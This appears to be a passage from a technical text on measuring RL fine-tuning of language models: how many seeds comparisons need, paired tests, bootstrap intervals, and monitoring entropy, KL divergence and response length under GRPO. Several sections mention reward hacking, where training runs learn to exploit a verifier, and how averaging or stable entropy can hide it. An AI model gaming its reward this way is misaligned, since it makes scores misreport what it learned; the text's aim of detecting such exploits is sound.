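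All of this assumes that scores vary symmetrically around a typical value. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs of one fine-tuning recipe scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The run that scored 68.7% left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The paper treats this as an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation. When a recipe sometimes fails, its failure rate is more informative than the standard deviation, but a few runs give a poor estimate of that rate. If one run in three fails, a set of three runs will include no failures about 30% of the time. Even eight runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 31%.

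### Using the same seeds for both recipes

Training both recipes with the same seeds lets a team compare them pair by pair. If each recipe's scores have variance σ² and the two recipes' scores on shared seeds have correlation ρ, the variance of each difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of runs needed.

Pairing runs by seed helps only if a seed that is lucky for one recipe tends to be lucky for the other. A shared seed can give both runs the same order of training questions, but the two policies soon learn from different answers, so the correlation between their results may be close to zero.

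*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* compares its method, VEP-RL, with DAPO (an established variant of GRPO), using the same three seeds for both. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

| Seed | DAPO | VEP-RL | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 84.64% | 87.88% | 3.24 |
| 43 | 84.18% | 87.88% | 3.70 |
| 44 | 84.79% | 87.29% | 2.50 |

The mean difference is 3.15 points and the standard deviation of the three differences is 0.61, which gives a standard error of 0.61/√3 = 0.35. With three pairs the t multiplier is 4.30, so the 95% interval is 3.15 ± 1.50, or about 1.6 to 4.7 points. The p-value is 0.012.

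That interval assumes that the three differences are independent draws from a roughly normal distribution, and three differences are too few to confirm this. One test that doesn't assume normality flips the sign of each difference at random and counts how often the resulting mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Three pairs have only eight sign patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. It takes at least six pairs to get below 0.05.

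The interval also applies only to these 14 benchmarks and to one model, since the researchers trained three models but repeated the training for only one. Seed 42 was their original run, and its result might be too high if they tuned the method on it. There is no sign of this in the other two seeds, which average 3.10 points.

Pairing made this interval wider than the 2.4 to 3.9 points that an unpaired calculation gives. VEP-RL happened to do worst on the seed where DAPO did best, and the correlation between their scores across the three seeds is about −0.7. A correlation from three pairs means very little, but the example shows why the plan should specify the test in advance.

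### What earlier reinforcement learning research found

Researchers who trained game-playing and robot-control agents ran into these problems first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* compared two groups of five identically configured runs on a simulated robot, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The test used the whole learning curve, so it does not measure the difference in final scores. Ten runs can also be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and even a valid test would find a significant difference in about six of them. Still, a five-run average can be far from the recipe's true mean. One standard algorithm averaged 3,043 reward points on the same simulated robot, with an interval from 1,920 to 4,165.

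The paper also criticizes reporting only the best few of many runs. With ten runs of one recipe, the best three average about 1.1σ above the true mean, so a team that does this only for its new recipe can report a gain even when that recipe is no better.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) applies power calculations to reinforcement learning. Its opening example compares two algorithms that perform equally well on a simulated robot, using five seeds each. Welch's test gives p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference runs from 259 to 1,564 reward points, so both statistical methods indicate a significant gain where there is none. Both calculations are correct, but a test at the 5% level will produce a false positive in one out of 20 such comparisons.

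A bootstrap interval is calculated by repeatedly resampling the observed scores, with replacement, and measuring how much the mean varies. This method doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it does assume that the observed scores represent the full range of possible scores, and three runs are too few for that. For the three VEP-RL differences, the simplest version of the bootstrap gives an interval from 2.50 to 3.70, which are the smallest and largest observed values. If differences vary symmetrically around their true mean, the range of three observations contains that mean only 75% of the time.

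*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) covers benchmarks made up of many games, where researchers had enough compute for only a few runs per game. An average over games can depend on one or two with extreme scores, while a median ignores the agent's scores on almost all of them. The paper recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It pairs this with a bootstrap interval that resamples the runs within each game.

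Both tools need care when a team applies them to language models. Suppose eight runs score 5, 42, 44, 45, 47, 48, 50 and 51. The ordinary mean is 41.5, but the interquartile mean is 46 because it excludes the two lowest and two highest scores, including the run that collapsed. The interquartile mean is reasonable for comparing typical performance, but a team that pays for every run also needs to know how often its recipe collapses.

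The team should also change the bootstrap to resample whole runs, or reduce each run to one average score, as the VEP-RL comparison did. Researchers usually train a separate game-playing agent for each game, so the runs for one game are independent of the runs for another. With language models, they usually train one model per run and test it on every benchmark, so a lucky run may score well on all of them. Resampling each benchmark separately would treat three runs on 14 benchmarks as 42 independent results.

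### How much training runs vary in practice

Five papers from 2026 repeat reinforcement learning runs of language models with new seeds. *WinDOM* trains a small model to find items on a computer screen, *Correctness vs Efficiency* trains models to write programs, and *DAGent* trains an agent for online research. *MLToolBench* trains agents to develop machine-learning systems, and *SD-Search*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues, trains a model that searches for information before answering. The table gives the standard deviation between runs for each paper.

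| Source | Model | Seeds | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WinDOM* | Small screen-reading model | 3 | About 0.2 to 0.5, estimated from the range |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion parameters | 3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion parameters | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* | 9 billion parameters | 3 | 0.3 |
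| *PRIOR* | 7 billion parameters | 3 | 0.2 and 1.1 |
| Ma and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | 5 | 0.8 |
| *MLToolBench*, correctness reward only | 35 billion parameters | 3 | 1.0 |
| *DAGent* | 8 billion parameters | 3 | Below 1.6 |

If σ is between 1.0 and 1.6 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 6 to 12 runs per recipe, far fewer than 98. But most of these estimates of σ come from three seeds, and researchers often run the extra seeds to show that their own method is stable. Recipes that gave erratic results may go unpublished. Some rewards also produce far more variation, as in the random-reward experiments by Mao and colleagues.

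"Seed" also means different things in these papers. In *WinDOM* it determines which 8,000 prompts the model trains on, their order and the sampling of rollouts. In *DAGent* it sets the order of the data and the starting values of a small set of added parameters. In *MLToolBench* every run starts from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so the spread between runs excludes variation from the fine-tuning. Supporting a claim about a whole training pipeline requires runs that repeat every stage, including any fine-tuning.

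In a five-seed comparison by Ma and colleagues, their method averaged 42.8% on seven question-answering benchmarks, and an earlier method, AutoRefine, averaged 40.4% when they retrained it. Both had a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The 95% interval for the difference is about 1.2 to 3.6 points, so five seeds were enough to make the gain convincing. Their method also leads MR-Search by 1.4 points, but they had only a single published figure for that method. If MR-Search varies as much between runs, the lead would have to exceed about 2 points to rule out luck. On the smallest benchmark, which has 125 questions, the standard deviations were 2.2 to 2.8 points, so a lead there would have to be larger still.

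A comparison needs few runs when the effect is large. *MLToolBench* reports that its own training method, SPICE, beat training with a reward for correct outcomes alone by 20.8 points on tasks like those in training. Every SPICE run beat every run of the alternative. With a standard deviation of about 1 point, three seeds are more than enough to detect a gap of that size.

The widest spread in this group of studies comes from the three supervised fine-tuning runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The paper compares this with a sampling error of ±3.4 points for a 1,000-question test and describes training variance as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% half-width, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the training standard deviation is about 2.5 times that. The 95% interval for the training standard deviation runs from 2.3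 to 27.7 points, so training noise was probably larger than sampling noise, but the interval is too wide to tell by how much.

The finding overturned five conclusions that the team had already written down. It also showed that σ depends on the metric. In all three runs, the models wrote their reasoning in Greek equally consistently, and the median length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Measuring such behaviour would take far fewer runs than measuring accuracy.

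### Where Verma's figures come from

Verma uses the formula for n to set a "variance budget", the number of seeds a claim needs before anyone should believe it. The book's σ of about 5 points gives the run counts calculated above. Verma stresses that σ must be the spread between independent training runs, and concludes that most small gains in published reinforcement learning work would fail this test.

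The book's own records suggest that its σ measures variation between repeated tests of one model, rather than between training runs. One of its main examples compares training with two number formats, BF16, which uses 16 bits per parameter, and NF4, which uses four. Over four seeds on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the standard deviation was 8.5 points for BF16 and 2.9 for NF4, and Verma calculates that the same claim would need 56 seeds with BF16 but only about 7 with NF4. The same results also list standard deviations of 4.1 and 3.2 points, again over four seeds, for the two starting models after zero steps of training. Those seeds can only be repeated tests of a fixed model, and the seeds for the trained models are very probably repeated tests too.

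Variation between repeated tests of the same model can explain spreads of this size. Hochlehnert and colleagues found standard deviations of about 4 to 7 points when they retested unchanged models on AIME 2024. The difference between the two formats may also be due to chance. The variances differ by a factor of 8.6, and with four scores each, a ratio at least that extreme occurs by chance about one time in nine.

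The origin of the 5-point figure is less clear. The eight standard deviations in that set of results average 5.5 points, so it may have come from the same kind of repeated test. If so, the arithmetic is correct, but it gives the number of times to test each checkpoint on a 30-question competition, not the number of training runs. A team could meet most of that need by sampling more answers, without retraining. There would then be no evidence for or against the claim that NF4 reduces the number of training runs.

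The same problem affects one of the book's strongest conclusions, which is that full fine-tuning with GRPO (updating all of a model's parameters) destroys the ability to reason in thinking mode, while updating a small set of added parameters preserves it. Verma describes the 14-billion-parameter model's 23.6-point loss in this mode as confirmed over several seeds. Repeated tests confirm that this checkpoint became worse. A second full fine-tuning run, in a different number format, also got worse, by 10.8 points, which makes bad luck less likely. But two runs with different settings can't show how often full fine-tuning with GRPO causes such a loss.

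### When a team can afford only one large run

A single run can support a claim about a recipe if the gain is large compared with a σ measured elsewhere. According to Ginjala and colleagues, when each recipe has one run, the scores must differ by more than 2.77σ (1.96 × √2 × σ). That is 2.8 points if σ is 1 point, and 14 points if σ is 5. A comparison with the starting model needs only 1.96σ, because the starting model is fixed and adds no training noise. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 62-point rise far exceeds both thresholds for any σ in the table above.

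It is hard to find a σ that applies to the large run. A team can estimate σ by training small replicas (smaller models or shorter runs of the same recipe) with many seeds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the 7-billion-parameter models varied more between seeds than the 32-billion-parameter ones, so their σ would have been a cautious estimate for the larger models. The three versions of the training data being compared also ranked in the same order in every run at the smaller size. Ginjala and colleagues, however, found that σ rose by 37% when they increased the training data from 100 to 460 hours, so a small replica would have made their larger runs look more reliable than they were.

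Replicas can also show whether the gain itself depends on scale. The team trains the baseline recipe at several budgets, fits a line or curve to the scores, and extends it to the budget of the large run. It can then check whether the one large run of the new recipe lands above the range in which a baseline run would be expected to fall. For a straight line, the standard error of that prediction is

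s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

where s is the typical distance of the scores from the line, n is the number of small runs, x is the logarithm of a run's budget, x̄ is the average of those values and x₀ is the value for the large run.

Suppose the team trains twice at each of four budgets, each ten times the last, and then predicts the score at a budget ten times the largest. If s is 1 point, the standard error is √(1 + 0.125 + 0.625), or 1.3 points. Eight scores and a two-parameter line give a t multiplier of 2.45, so the prediction has an error bar of ±3.2 points. A large run therefore has to land more than 3.2 points above the line to count as evidence for the new recipe. The error bar assumes that scores keep following the line. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the true curve has to flatten eventually, and a fit to small budgets may not show where.

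If neither approach is possible, the team can still make a narrower claim, such as "this checkpoint scores 4 points higher than the starting model on these tests." A good test is enough to support that claim, but the team would need more runs to claim that the recipe adds 4 points.

Verma also accepts a single run for quantities that the run itself measures many times. One example is the number of tokens accepted when a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check, a method that speeds up text generation. This number varied little across prompts and sampling temperatures, so one run was enough to estimate it to within about 2%. The book doesn't extend this to accuracy gains from training or to claims that a method is stable, because those depend on differences between runs. It also advises checking software versions before blaming the seed when a result can't be reproduced.

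### What more seeds cannot catch

Running more seeds averages out only the variation that comes from the seed. It doesn't remove problems that affect every run in the same way, such as a bad baseline prompt, a contaminated test, or a reward hack that every run learns, as in the two-digit verifier experiment by Moya and colleagues.

Reward hacking can make a gain look more certain. If every run finds the same exploit and reaches nearly the same high score, the spread between runs shrinks.

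A hack that only some runs discover is easier to notice, provided the team trains enough runs. If one run in ten finds the exploit, there is a 43% chance that eight runs will all miss it, and runs that find it may start exploiting it at different steps. Averaging also hides such a run. If seven runs gain nothing and the eighth gains 24 points by cheating, the mean gain is 3 points. The team should therefore look at each run's score separately and read the answers from any outlier, including a run that scored unusually well.

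## What the policy's entropy shows

Reading answers from every run takes a lot of time, so a team can use the policy's entropy to decide where to look first. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and training software can log it at every step with almost no extra computation. A sharp fall or rise can mean that a run is going wrong, but entropy also changes sharply in runs that go well.

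### Calculating entropy

If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If a policy gives four tokens a probability of 25% each, every token contributes −0.25 × ln 0.25 = 0.347 nats, for a total entropy of 1.39 nats. If it gives one token 97% and the other three 1% each, the likely token contributes 0.030 nats and each of the others 0.046, for a total of 0.17. A policy with entropy H has the same entropy as an even choice among e^H tokens, which is four tokens in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

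A run's entropy is usually averaged over every token position in the sampled answers. This average can be low even when the answers vary, because many tokens, such as the end of a long word, are almost certain given the text before them.

A policy's entropy does not depend on whether its tokens are correct. A policy that gives 97% probability to the right token has the same entropy as one that gives 97% to a wrong token, if both spread the remaining 3% the same way.

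### Why training usually lowers entropy

Suppose a policy starts its solutions in one of four ways, with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Its entropy is 0.94 nats. If the common approach earns above-average rewards, an update that raises its odds by half takes its probability to 78% and lowers the entropy to 0.77 nats. If one of the rare approaches earns them instead, the same increase in odds takes its probability from 10% to 14% and raises the entropy to 1.00 nats.

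Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived the general rule. To a first approximation,

change in entropy = −η × covariance(ln p, advantage)

where η is the size of the update. The covariance is positive when likely choices have higher advantages than unlikely ones, and entropy then falls. In their runs it stayed mostly positive. They explain that, early in training, the models tended to be right when they were confident.

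The fall in entropy then makes further exploration harder. In a group of eight answers, an approach with a probability of 10% appears at least once 57% of the time. At 1% it appears 8% of the time, and at 0.1% it appears less than 1% of the time. GRPO can't reinforce an approach that never appears, so the policy may lose a strategy that would have solved harder problems.

In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the policy's entropy while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero. Some token updates raised entropy, but those that lowered it had a larger total effect.

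Entropy also depends on the limits on how far a token's probability can move in one update. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. The upper limit mainly restricts how much rare tokens can gain in probability, so many teams loosen it to maintain exploration.

Entropy can also rise sharply. Penalizing a likely answer moves its probability to many alternatives, some of which may be nonsense. Too large a bonus for uncertainty has a similar effect, because the policy can then get more reward by being unpredictable than by solving the task.

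### Can entropy predict accuracy?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming, without trying to preserve entropy. They found that accuracy on validation questions, R, closely followed

R = −a × e^H + b

They fitted a and b separately for each model and set of training data. At zero entropy, the formula gives R = b − a, which they interpret as the highest accuracy the model can reach. With invented values of a = 0.4 and b = 1.1, accuracy is 44% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 66% at 0.1 and 70% at zero. A run at an entropy of 0.1 would therefore have only 4 points left to gain.

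The formula also made good short-range predictions. When fitted to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models, it predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 points in programming.

A close fit does not show that losing entropy causes the gain. In these runs entropy kept falling while accuracy rose and then levelled off, and plotting two quantities that each move in one direction against each other will give a smooth curve. Cui and colleagues say the relation may not be universal, since other researchers saw different patterns with other models and data.

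*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) held entropy near its starting level to test how it relates to accuracy. The researchers measured entropy on 1,000 training prompts before the run, then used an adjustable bonus to keep it from staying below that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose and ended higher than in a run without the bonus, so a model can improve without a lasting drop in entropy.

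The relation between entropy and performance may also change during a run. According to *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025), early gains come with falling entropy in wrong answers, while later gains depend on reinforcing tokens where entropy is still high.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods and found that their ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH-500, compared with the best score of 77.2% at that size.

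Preserving entropy can still be worthwhile. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that restrain updates on tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov excludes some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to their probabilities. *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the open-source training library verl, gives average scores for a 32-billion-parameter model of 45.8% with GRPO, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. The average gain for a 7-billion-parameter model was only 2.0 points.

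### A cutoff to apply before training

Entropy may already be low when reinforcement learning begins. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen programming model on example solutions and saved five checkpoints. They trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps and repeated the whole experiment with three seeds.

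| Epochs of fine-tuning | Entropy before RL (nats) | pass@1 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The checkpoint with the best pass@1 before reinforcement learning did worst during it. In one seed, its pass@1 fell from 8.5% to 2.0% between steps 50 and 200.

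Aphale and Liu propose flagging a checkpoint before training if its entropy is below 0.18 nats, and flagging a run if its entropy falls by more than 50% between steps 10 and 150. Stopping at step 150 instead of step 400 would avoid 62.5% of the training steps.

Both cutoffs come from one seed, and even on that seed the checks missed a bad checkpoint. The 3.8-epoch checkpoint passed both checks because its entropy was 0.192 nats and fell only 28% during the early steps, but it had the second-lowest pass@10.

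Aphale and Liu warn that the cutoffs apply only to this group of Qwen checkpoints, but they expect lower entropy to predict worse results more generally. Their results for a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, do not support this expectation. Its checkpoint with the highest entropy (0.399 nats) had the lowest peak pass@10 (86.1%), while the one with the lowest entropy (0.185 nats) reached 88.8%. They attribute the difference from Qwen to the DeepSeek model's much higher starting accuracy, which gave it enough correct answers to learn from.

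The damage to the Qwen model also looks smaller in a later evaluation with 128 answers per problem. After reinforcement learning, pass@10 was 59.7% for the 1.0-epoch checkpoint and 55.3% for the 5.8-epoch one. The 1.9-epoch checkpoint did best, at 64.3%, although its entropy before reinforcement learning was below the cutoff, so a team that discarded every checkpoint below the cutoff would have lost it.

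Entropy may not have caused the difference. It fell as fine-tuning went on, so this experiment can't separate its effect from other effects of long fine-tuning. Aphale and Liu also tried label smoothing, which raises entropy by spreading a little probability over the whole vocabulary. The resulting model reached a pass@10 of only 21.4% during reinforcement learning, the lowest in the study, though they used just one seed. The probability that label smoothing spread evidently did not go to useful alternatives.

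The 0.18 cutoff also depends on how entropy was measured. The measurements cover only the first token after the prompt, not the whole answer. The figure from before training is an average over 40 problems, while the figure during training is the lowest of five values. A team that averages over whole answers can't use the same cutoff.

### Runs that collapsed and runs that exploded

Verma trained five versions of the search agent and logged the entropy of each.

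| Version | Method | What happened to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | Starting recipe | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps |
| v2 and v3 | Constant bonus for entropy | Collapsed with a small bonus, exploded with a large one |
| v4 | Looser upper limit on probability changes | Fell later than in v1, but still collapsed |
| v5 | Clip-Cov | Settled at about 0.73, then drifted to about 0.64 by step 750 |

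Although the v1 run did not crash and its reward could still have looked acceptable, the agent had stopped improving. Verma warns that the v4 run was more misleading because entropy stayed healthy long enough that a short experiment would have ended before the collapse.

Verma concludes from v2 and v3 that no constant bonus can work, because the pressure on entropy changes during training. Two versions are too few to establish this, but the explanation is consistent with the success of the adjustable bonus in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*.

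Between steps 500 and 750 of v5, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on Natural Questions and 5.6 on TriviaQA while entropy drifted down. With about 36 questions per dataset, those gains amount to three more correct answers on Natural Questions and two on TriviaQA. Verma also describes v5's entropy as swinging by smaller and smaller amounts, but the book's curve fills in the shape between logged values.

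In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which the reward collapsed while entropy rose sharply. They tested four combinations of two 4-billion-parameter models and three datasets. They defined a collapse as the reward falling below half its value within 50 updates and staying there for at least 10. The runs collapsed between about step 160 and step 600.

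They then estimated how much each token's update would change entropy and left out the updates that would raise it most. All four runs stayed stable throughout the experiments. When they also left out the updates that would lower entropy most, training collapsed sooner than with no filter. For Gemma3-4B on MATH-500, it collapsed at about step 250 instead of step 500. The first filter therefore can't have worked merely by reducing the amount of training, since the second removed even more updates.

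This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the updates and saw the result. But they chose settings they knew would make training collapse, so the experiments can't show how often entropy rises in a healthy run. Entropy also rose at about the same time as reward fell, so the rise may give little warning.

### Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

Low entropy can stop GRPO from learning, because a group in which all answers earn the same reward produces no update. If each answer has a probability p of being correct, the probability that a group of g answers all get the same reward is

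(1 − p)^g + p^g

| Chance that one answer is correct | Groups of 8 with no difference in reward |
|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 8.3% | 50% |
| 18.7% | 19% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 98% | 85% |

The share of groups whose answers are all wrong or all right is high both when the model nearly always fails and when it nearly always succeeds. A team should therefore log the all-wrong groups, which suggest that the model is stuck, separately from the all-right groups, which suggest that it needs harder prompts.

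Aphale and Liu used this formula to calculate that 85% of groups gave their worst checkpoint no signal at step 200. Counting the groups is more reliable than applying the formula to average accuracy. If a model always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half, its average accuracy is 50%, and the formula gives 1% as the share of groups with no signal, when the true share is 100%. Some training programs discard such groups automatically, so the groups have to be counted before that step.

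*Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a run that got stuck in this way despite using Clip-Cov. At step 3,600 the model solved 60.8% of MATH-500. 400 steps later it solved 0.2%, and it never recovered. Around the time of the failure, most updates contained no differences in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

### Distance from the starting model

Entropy can stay the same while the policy changes completely. Suppose a policy gives 97% to token A and 1% to each of three others, and training switches the 97% to token B. Its entropy is 0.17 nats before and after. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence registers the switch:

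KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here p is the current policy and q is the starting model. KL is zero when they are identical. For the switch from A to B, it is 4.39 nats.

A sudden jump in KL is a good reason to read some of the model's answers, since the policy may have started producing a new pattern, possibly one that exploits the verifier. But KL also grows when a model learns something useful, so a large value alone doesn't indicate failure.

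Limiting KL does not guarantee good training either. When Aphale and Liu added a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, the highest pass@10 fell from 82.4% to 68.4% for the 1.0-epoch checkpoint and from 52.7% to 46.1% for the 5.8-epoch one. They tried only one penalty strength, with one seed.

### Disagreement between the training and sampling software

Many teams use one program to generate answers quickly and another to calculate the updates. Both hold the same parameters, but differences in how they do the arithmetic can give a token slightly different probabilities. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, measure the disagreement with the ratio

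ρ = probability in the training software / probability in the sampling software

If the two programs give a token probabilities of 52% and 50%, ρ is 1.04. The mismatch at a training step is the standard deviation of ρ over all tokens. It would be zero if both programs gave every token the same probability.

Dong and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and found that the mismatch grew during training, even though the software copied the parameters across at every step. Correcting the update for the mismatch slowed both this growth and the fall in entropy, and improved validation accuracy. Stricter limits on changes in token probabilities, which many teams use to stabilize training, made the mismatch grow faster.

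Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to small numerical differences, which can send a token through different parts of the network. Verma estimates that about 10% of tokens take a different route during an update than they did when the model generated the answer.

Dong and colleagues describe a growing mismatch as one of the main signs of instability that teams monitor in these models. A team can see how much warning the mismatch gives by checking in the logs of failed runs which signal changed first. In Verma's later search-agent runs, the number of search turns per question jumped first, about 15 steps before the reward fell.

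### When low entropy is harmless

Many models learn most while their entropy is falling fastest. In the runs by Cui and colleagues, on average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. A rule that stopped training as soon as average entropy halved would have ended a typical run while it was improving fastest.

Entropy can also fall when the reward contains no information. Chen and colleagues found that, under random rewards, entropy fell when they limited changes in token probabilities and rose when they removed the limit. The score often improved without the limit, so a rise or fall in entropy did not reliably show whether the model was getting better.

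Lower entropy may accompany a safety benefit. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, had a separate model read the written reasoning of two models in training and look for signs that hints in the prompt had influenced the answers. In most cases, the reasoning was easier to monitor at checkpoints with lower entropy. For one model on medical questions, the correlation between entropy and monitorability was about −0.82. The pattern did not hold on every task, and it does not show that lower entropy caused the improvement, but it is another reason not to treat every fall in entropy as damage.

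### What an entropy alarm should trigger

A team should set its entropy limits from earlier runs of a similar recipe, measured in the same way, because entropy levels don't transfer between tasks. Verma's search agent held steady at around 0.7 nats, while one group of mixture-of-experts runs on mathematics reached 2.7 to 3.8.

Under the sample plan for recipes A and B, the team reads 200 answers if entropy falls below its lowest value in earlier stable runs. The experiments by YSS and colleagues are a good reason to add an upper limit as well. When entropy crosses either limit, the team should save the current checkpoint and compare it with one from before the change, using development questions and not the held-out test. The comparison should include pass@k as well as pass@1, because a loss of variety may reduce pass@k first.

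| What the comparison finds | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Many groups are all right, and development scores have risen | The model has learned these prompts | Continue, with harder prompts |
| Many groups are all wrong, and development scores have fallen | The policy has collapsed | Return to the earlier checkpoint and change the recipe |
| The training and sampling software disagree more than before | The updates use inaccurate probabilities | Fix the software before judging the recipe |
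| Reward has risen, but development scores have not | Possible reward hacking | Read answers and use an independent scorer |

The team still needs the other checks even if the entropy alarm doesn't go off. A policy can switch from a legitimate method to an exploit and use the exploit just as consistently, so its entropy may hardly change.

Dropping the runs that trigger the alarm can also bias a comparison, because the average of the remaining runs would make the recipe look better than it is. Under the sample plan, a run that collapses keeps its score, so a run that the team stops early should count with the score it had when it was stopped.

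## What response length shows

Training software can easily log the length of every answer. Answers can grow longer during training because longer reasoning solves more problems, and many researchers took the steady growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Length can also rise because a learned scorer gives long text higher scores, or because the loss (the quantity that each update is meant to reduce) penalizes long wrong answers too lightly. A token limit pushes answers to be shorter, because only those that finish within it can earn the reward.

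### When longer answers are better answers

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) describes both useful and useless growth in response length. Over 80 training iterations, DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy more than tripled while its answers grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200. In some unstable runs, though, models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so their answers grew without deeper reasoning.

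Even when longer answers are more accurate, the model may not have learned something new. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. Its accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its average answer grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200. But with thinking mode on, the untrained model already scored 74%, using 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per answer. The researchers also restored the original values of the part of the trained model's internal activations that differs between the two modes, and three-quarters of the gain disappeared. Training had mostly brought back a way of reasoning that the model already had. The gain is real for anyone running the model with thinking mode off, but it is weak evidence that the model learned new skills from the reward.

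### A length bias in the loss

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, then averages over the answer's tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 when it has 1,000. The update discourages each token of the shorter answer ten times as strongly, so over many updates wrong answers tend to get longer. For right answers, the same averaging favours short ones.

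Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It divides by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of by each answer's length. The table uses a constant of 1,000.

| Answer | Tokens | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short | 100 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
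| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Right, short | 100 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table leaves that change out and keeps every advantage at +1 or −1.

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with each method. Answers grew longer as the reward rose under both methods, but only under GRPO did they keep growing after the reward began to level off. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter than the GRPO model's, and its accuracy held up. In a Llama model with extra mathematical pre-training, GRPO raised accuracy and length together, which could easily have been mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning. Dr. GRPO removed much of the growth in length.

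The same bias appears in implementations of PPO, an older algorithm. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations, and all five divided by answer length, although PPO's formula doesn't. A team therefore has to read its training code to know whether the code has this bias.

The bias depends on how often the model succeeds. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that high accuracy pushes length down, because most answers are right and the short ones get more weight, while low accuracy pushes it up. It describes the effect as modest in GRPO, where the two pressures roughly balance, and stronger in GSPO, a variant that compares probabilities for whole answers instead of single tokens.

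### Other explanations for the growth

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) blame longer answers on spreading one reward evenly over all the tokens in an answer, combined with dividing by the answer's length. Because every token gets equal credit, the update can't distinguish a useful step from filler. When they trained two small Qwen models, answers first became shorter and then longer. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining a few given numbers to reach a target, wrong answers grew longer while right ones stayed about the same length. They conclude that wrong answers caused most of the increase.

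That result fits equally well with the bias that Liu and colleagues describe. Every method that Samineni and colleagues compared spreads credit evenly across an answer's tokens, so their experiments can't isolate the effect of doing so. Dr. GRPO also spreads the reward evenly, yet it removed much of the growth in the length of wrong answers, so the division by length must account for that part. Spreading the reward evenly could have contributed to the rest.

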